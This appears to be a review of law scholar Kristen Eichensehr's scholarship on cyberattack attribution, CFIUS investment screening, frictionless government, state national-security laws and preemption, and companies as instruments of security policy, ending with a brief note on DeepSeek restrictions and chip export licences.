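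International law does not yet require governments to publish evidence when they accuse another country of a cyberattack. Such a rule could develop as customary international law, which forms when countries consistently do something because they believe the law requires it. The United States and its allies now often publish some evidence, but as of May 2020 the United States, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands maintained that international law did not oblige them to. Brian Egan, then the State Department's Legal Adviser, called it "a policy choice" in a 2016 speech quoted in Just Security's *Cyberattack Attribution and International Law*, Eichensehr's summary of her article. As long as these governments hold that position, their practice cannot become customary law. Eichensehr thinks they are right about the current law, at least for attacks too minor to count as armed attacks,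 but short-sighted to keep it that way.

Eichensehr's main reason for requiring evidence is that false accusations could distort the rules. If a government falsely blamed a power failure in a large city on a rival's cyberattack and gave no evidence, the rival would have nothing specific to refute. The accuser could then claim that countries already treat power grids as fair targets, and attack one itself. If the law required evidence, other countries would have grounds to disregard that claim. She argues that the United States would also benefit, because it is active in cyberspace and will face accusations of its own.

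The most serious objection is that publishing evidence can reveal how a government spies. Eichensehr accepts this but replies that the United States has already published detailed accusations without revealing much that was secret, and that companies have made convincing cases without government secrets. Her reply holds for the cases that governments chose to publish, which were presumably the easier ones. Companies are also not impartial checkers of such accusations. According to *Digital Switzerlands*, officials of the American security company FireEye admitted in 2018 that they remove US and allied hackers from customers' systems but do not publicise those intrusions.

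Her rule would stop victims from making accusations when the only good evidence is secret. She accepts this because she prefers a smaller number of believable accusations to a larger number that people cannot believe. The rule would be hardest on countries with weak technical capabilities, which would struggle to gather evidence that others could check. Microsoft and others had proposed an international body to attribute attacks, and Eichensehr thinks one could help such countries investigate, provided that governments and companies also kept making their own accusations.

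## Research on companies in national security policy, 2021 to 2026

In *Digital Switzerlands*, Eichensehr wrote about companies that resist governments. Her later articles on companies, most of them co-authored, examine how governments intervene in business for security reasons. The Trump and Biden administrations both declared that "economic security is national security" and relied heavily on sanctions, export controls and limits on investment.

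### Security reviews of foreign investment

*National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (Eichensehr and Hwang 2023) examined how security reviews had spread through the buying and selling of companies. Cathy Hwang, a corporate law scholar, was then Eichensehr's colleague at Virginia. The paper focused mainly on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of executive-branch agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks. CFIUS can demand changes to a deal, and the president can block one or order the buyer to undo it after it has closed.

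In 1987, CFIUS reviewed its first deal, the proposed sale of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Silicon Valley chipmaker, to Fujitsu of Japan. Fairchild called off the sale, reportedly under pressure from the Reagan administration. CFIUS rarely intervened over the next two decades. The law professor David Zaring counted 37 in-depth reviews among more than 1,800 filings between 1998 and 2009.

In 2018 Congress extended the reach of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) to some real estate deals near sensitive sites, and to some investments that do not give the foreign buyer control, if the American business deals in critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data. By the early 2020s CFIUS was reviewing hundreds of deals a year and had moved well beyond defence contractors. In 2019, for example, the Chinese owner of the dating app Grindr agreed to sell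 it.

Eichensehr and Hwang call this expansion "national security creep", a term they also apply beyond CFIUS. Other countries have set up similar reviews, some with American encouragement. Britain blocked its first deal under a new screening law in July 2022, as Eichensehr and Hwang (2022) noted in *National Security Creep in Cross-Border Investments*. The United States has also barred Americans from investing in companies linked to China's military and surveillance industries. Eichensehr and Hwang ask whether allies will eventually use their new reviews against American investors.

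They also think national security creep upsets the usual reasoning about contracts. In one standard account, the cost of a contract is the cost of negotiating and drafting it, plus the probability of a lawsuit multiplied by what the lawsuit would cost. Careful drafting can pay for itself by making a lawsuit less likely, but it does little to make a CFIUS intervention less likely, since that depends on how officials see the buyer and the technology. CFIUS does not publicly confirm which deals it is reviewing, and it can intervene after closing.

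The parties can limit their risk by notifying CFIUS in advance and agreeing on who pays if it objects. Eichensehr and Hwang show that there is a new source of uncertainty, but they leave its effect on the number of deals to further research.

Eichensehr and Hwang also worry about the courts. Judges usually defer to the executive branch on national security, partly because it has information they lack. If the government labels more economic decisions as national security decisions, judges could extend that deference to all of them. They could also defer less in every national security case, or keep full deference for traditional threats and examine economic ones more closely. Eichensehr and Hwang saw early signs of a shift away from deference. Court rulings have been mixed. Courts blocked Trump's 2020 bans on TikTok and WeChat, but in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok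 unless its Chinese owner sold it. Because Congress passed that law, the case is an imperfect test of deference to the president.

### Frictionless government

The TikTok law passed with support from both parties. Deeks and Eichensehr (2024) argue in *Frictionless Government and Foreign Relations* that extreme agreement should sometimes worry people rather than reassure them. They use "frictionless government" for situations in which both parties, both houses of Congress and the president overwhelmingly agree on a set of policies.

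Eichensehr and her co-author argue that a president who expects hostile hearings, a lawsuit or a fight between agencies has a reason to look for a plan's weak points before announcing it, and that officials can skip this step if everyone already agrees. They draw on the psychologist Irving Janis's idea of groupthink, in which members of a close group care more about staying unanimous than about weighing the alternatives realistically. They expect three kinds of harm from such agreement: policies that start or escalate conflicts, policies that provoke adversaries into damaging American security, and unlawful treatment of people at home whom the public associates with the enemy.

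The last of these describes the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, one of Deeks and Eichensehr's three historical cases, along with the conduct of the Vietnam War and the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also discuss American policy on China, and on Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

The mechanism is plausible, but three notorious episodes can't show how often agreement leads to bad policy. That would require a comparison with policies that had broad support and worked, and with bitterly contested ones that failed. Agreement may also just mean that the threat is real. These objections don't refute the claim, which is only that extreme consensus should sometimes cause concern. It is more useful as a warning to officials than as a prediction.

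The condition can also end. By the time the authors finished their next article in October 2025, they found the second Trump administration's approach to Russia hard to interpret, while officials still described China as the leading threat.

To bring disagreement back, Eichensehr and Deeks suggest steps that Congress and the executive branch could take. They also look to outsiders, namely companies, foreign governments, and state and local governments. In *Entrepreneurial Federalism and the New National Security* (2026), a podcast episode hosted by Scott R. Anderson of Lawfare, Eichensehr said that the idea of looking to state and local governments led to their next article. When she and Deeks examined what states were doing, they found a great many actions, and those on China tended to reinforce federal policy.

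### State laws on China and Russia

*Federalism and the New National Security* (2025), by Deeks and Eichensehr, describes state action on national security. Thirty-nine states had restricted TikTok on government devices, and Montana had tried to ban the app. Arkansas, Mississippi and Tennessee had restricted government use of Chinese drones, which many American police forces fly. At least 22 states passed laws on foreign ownership of property in 2023 and 2024. Florida's law, among the strictest, limits purchases near military bases by people from several countries. For people whose permanent home is in China and who are not US citizens or permanent residents, the limits apply statewide.

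States also acted against Russia. New Jersey refused to renew a contract with Kyocera's American document-equipment company. The company did no business in Russia and broke the state's rules only because its Japanese parent also owned a Russian company.

Deeks and Eichensehr use the term "entrepreneurial federalism" for states making security-related law on their own initiative, outside any federal programme. Montana, for example, regulated TikTok without being given that role by the federal government. By contrast, Congress designed Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and gave states a part in running it. In a footnote, Deeks and Eichensehr compare the states to companies, described in Eichensehr's 2017 article, that had taken on government-like cybersecurity work without direction from the government.

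They think states can help by supplementing federal policy, for example by checking the reports that foreign buyers of farmland must file with the federal government. States can also object to federal policy and make officials defend or change it. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the governors of New York and New Jersey refused to let the Soviet foreign minister's plane land. The State Department complained, but the White House sided with the governors.

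The states lack the federal government's intelligence about China, and their officials are easier targets for foreign influence. US intelligence officials have warned that China uses American mayors' wish for zoo pandas as leverage.

### Preempting no more than necessary

Whether these laws survive depends largely on preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. Congress often fails to say which state laws it means to displace, so judges have to infer it. They can choose among several theories:

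- Under impossibility preemption, a state law falls if nobody can obey both it and the federal law.
- Under obstacle preemption, it falls if it interferes with what a particular federal law is meant to achieve.
- Under field preemption, it falls because federal rules are so extensive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to act on the subject at all.
- Under dormant foreign affairs preemption, it falls because it intrudes on foreign relations, even if the federal government has done nothing on the matter.

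Deeks and Eichensehr urge judges who strike down a state law to use the narrowest sufficient theory, usually one of the first two. A ruling that Montana's TikTok ban interferes with a CFIUS negotiation would not affect other state laws, while a ruling that Montana has entered the field of foreign affairs could threaten a sensible law that another state passes ten years later.

The Montana judge ruled on both grounds, but the authors think the second was unnecessary. They prefer the approach of the New Jersey judge in the Kyocera case, who found that the state's law conflicted with the more carefully targeted federal sanctions and ruled on that ground alone.

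If a state law also discriminates, they think the judge should consider first whether it conflicts with a federal statute, and then whether it violates equal protection, before declaring a whole field off limits to the states. An equal protection ruling usually applies settled law to particular facts and may mean more to the people the state mistreated.

They still think federal law should preempt state laws in many circumstances. Eichensehr had argued in a 2022 essay, *CFIUS Preemption*, that the federal review process displaces a Texas law on infrastructure contracts for any deal CFIUS can review.

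A drawback of narrow rulings is that they settle less. The New Jersey order protected only Kyocera, so another company would have needed its own lawsuit if the state had not cut back its list. A company can usually afford a lawsuit, but a Chinese graduate student who wants to buy a flat in Florida may not be able to.

### The Grand Forks case and the objections

The paper's best example of a useful local decision comes from Grand Forks, North Dakota, where Fufeng, a Chinese company, planned to build an agricultural processing plant near a US military base. CFIUS looked at the project and concluded that it had no jurisdiction, because its rules covered land near listed bases and this base was not listed for such a purchase. In January 2023 the Air Force told North Dakota's senators that the project was "a significant threat to national security". The city council cancelled it on 6 February.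 That August the government amended the CFIUS rules, and the new rules would have covered the project.

The city filled a gap that the federal government had left unintentionally, as the Air Force's letter and the later amendment both confirm. Grand Forks is also an unusually easy case because the Air Force had told the council what the federal government wanted. Judges rarely get such direct guidance. The federal government filed nothing in the Montana case. In the Florida case, it opposed the law on other grounds without mentioning preemption, and the trial judge took that omission as a sign that the law did not seriously interfere with federal policy.

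In *The New National Security and the Old Federalism* (2026), the immigration scholar Hiroshi Motomura accepts the account of what states are doing but doubts that judges can tell useful help from interference. Congress often leaves a gap on purpose, as part of a compromise. A state that put a surveillance camera on every street corner to help enforce federal drug laws would catch more dealers, but it might also undermine a deliberate federal choice to protect privacy. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty on unauthorised immigrants who worked, because Congress had chosen to punish employers instead.

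Deeks and Eichensehr partly anticipate this. They say state help is most welcome when weak federal enforcement results from a lack of money or attention rather than a policy choice, but they give judges only limited means of telling the difference. They ask Congress and the executive branch to file briefs explaining their views, but the Montana and Florida cases suggest that the federal government often won't do so.

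Motomura also points out that a state can influence national policy even if it loses in court. A federal judge held that federal law preempted much of California's Proposition 187, a 1994 ballot measure against public benefits for undocumented residents, but Congress passed legislation with similar aims in 1996. This weakens the claim that broad preemption would keep states from influencing national policy. He proposes that judges deciding preemption consider the risk that a state law will violate people's rights, instead of treating rights as a separate question.

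Another objection is that state resistance may be mostly partisan. The law professor Jessica Bulman-Pozen has described how states led by one party challenge presidents from the other. If the new security laws followed that pattern, states would object to bad policies only when the other party was in power, and judges who gave them room to act would mainly be enabling party conflict.

Deeks and Eichensehr reply that the pattern does not hold here. Federal measures against China had strong support in both parties, and Republican-led and Democratic-led states adopted many of the same kinds of law. Their argument is right about TikTok on government phones and about Russia, where New Jersey, New York and California all acted under Democratic governors. It is less convincing for the most aggressive measures, which Montana and Florida adopted under Republican governors.

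If both parties agree about China, the states have little reason to challenge federal policy on it, and the authors concede that states have so far mostly reinforced the consensus. The case for states as a check on China policy therefore depends on what they might do later.

Eichensehr said on the Lawfare podcast that a federal appeals court ruled in the Florida case in November 2025 that the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge the ban on purchases. The court did not decide whether the ban was lawful.

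### Companies as instruments of policy

*National Security and the New Command Economy* (Eichensehr and Deeks 2026), forthcoming in the Harvard National Security Journal, starts from several deals the second Trump administration made in the name of security. The government took stakes in the chipmaker Intel and in companies that produce critical minerals. It obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives it a say over certain company decisions. It also required semiconductor companies to hand over a percentage of their profits from sales to China in exchange for export licences.

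The authors see "overtones of a command economy", in which the state and not the market picks the winners. They also place the deals in a longer trend, because administrations of both parties had spent a decade relying on companies to carry out security policy. They identify five roles that companies now play:

- They are links in supply chains that matter for security, which leads the government to involve itself in the companies.
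- They enforce economic security rules, on others or on themselves, as a bank does when it checks a payment against a sanctions list.
- They act as proxies for the government on national security.
- They make products that the government uses as leverage in negotiations.
- They pay the government in exchange for security-related approvals.

The authors judge these roles by public law values, the standard Eichensehr applied to companies in her 2017 cybersecurity article. Their list of values now includes legality and rationality as well as accountability and fairness. They are now also concerned that the government itself may escape those standards by working through companies.

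Some of the harm comes from the arrangement itself. A company acting for the government has its own interests and may not do what the government or the public wants. Much of what it does is also harder for outsiders to see. According to the paper, the arrangement gives both sides incentives to break the law, and some of the recent deals were illegal.

The chip payments add a profit motive. Officials deciding on an export licence are supposed to ask whether the sale would endanger the country. If the government earns money from each sale, it has a reason to approve dangerous sales, and to invent security concerns about harmless ones so that it can charge for dropping them. This seems the strongest part of the argument because an honest official with a budget to balance would have the same incentive, so it does not depend on anyone in the current administration being corrupt.

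The comparison with a command economy is looser. The government also took large stakes in carmakers and banks during the 2008–2009 financial crisis and later sold them. Those were rescues of failing firms, so the precedent is imperfect, but it shows that public ownership can be temporary. The authors' prediction that the United States will end up "both less safe and economically weaker" is an economic and strategic forecast that legal analysis can only partly support.

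For each risk, Eichensehr and Deeks propose remedies for Congress, the executive branch, companies or allied governments. They had already named foreign governments as a possible source of friction, which helps explain why they include allies. Companies may now be a weaker source of friction. In *Digital Switzerlands*, Eichensehr relied on their willingness to fight the government in court, but a company that needs an export licence, or has the government as a shareholder, has more to lose by suing.

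### Constitutional law and AI

Eichensehr continued to write about the separation of powers. In *The Youngstown Canon* (2021), she examined what courts infer from bills that the president has vetoed. The Supreme Court has suggested that federal action displaces more state law when Congress and the president agree, and she suggested that it should perhaps displace less when they disagree. In *Major Questions About International Agreements* (2024), she and Oona Hathaway asked what the major questions doctrine could mean for US international agreements. Under that doctrine, the Supreme Court now requires clear authorisation from Congress before the executive branch decides questions of great economic or political importance.

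Deeks and Eichensehr write little about artificial intelligence in their joint work on security. They briefly discuss DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released a powerful language model in January 2025. A dozen states had restricted it on government devices, and 21 state attorneys general had asked Congress to do the same for federal devices, over worries about data security and privacy. Their work also touches on AI through export licences for semiconductors, the hardware on which AI depends. Both topics concern control over products that cross borders, not how AI systems behave or how their makers should run them. The federalism article predates the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and the abstract of the command economy article does not mention it, so neither is evidence of Eichensehr's view of the dispute.
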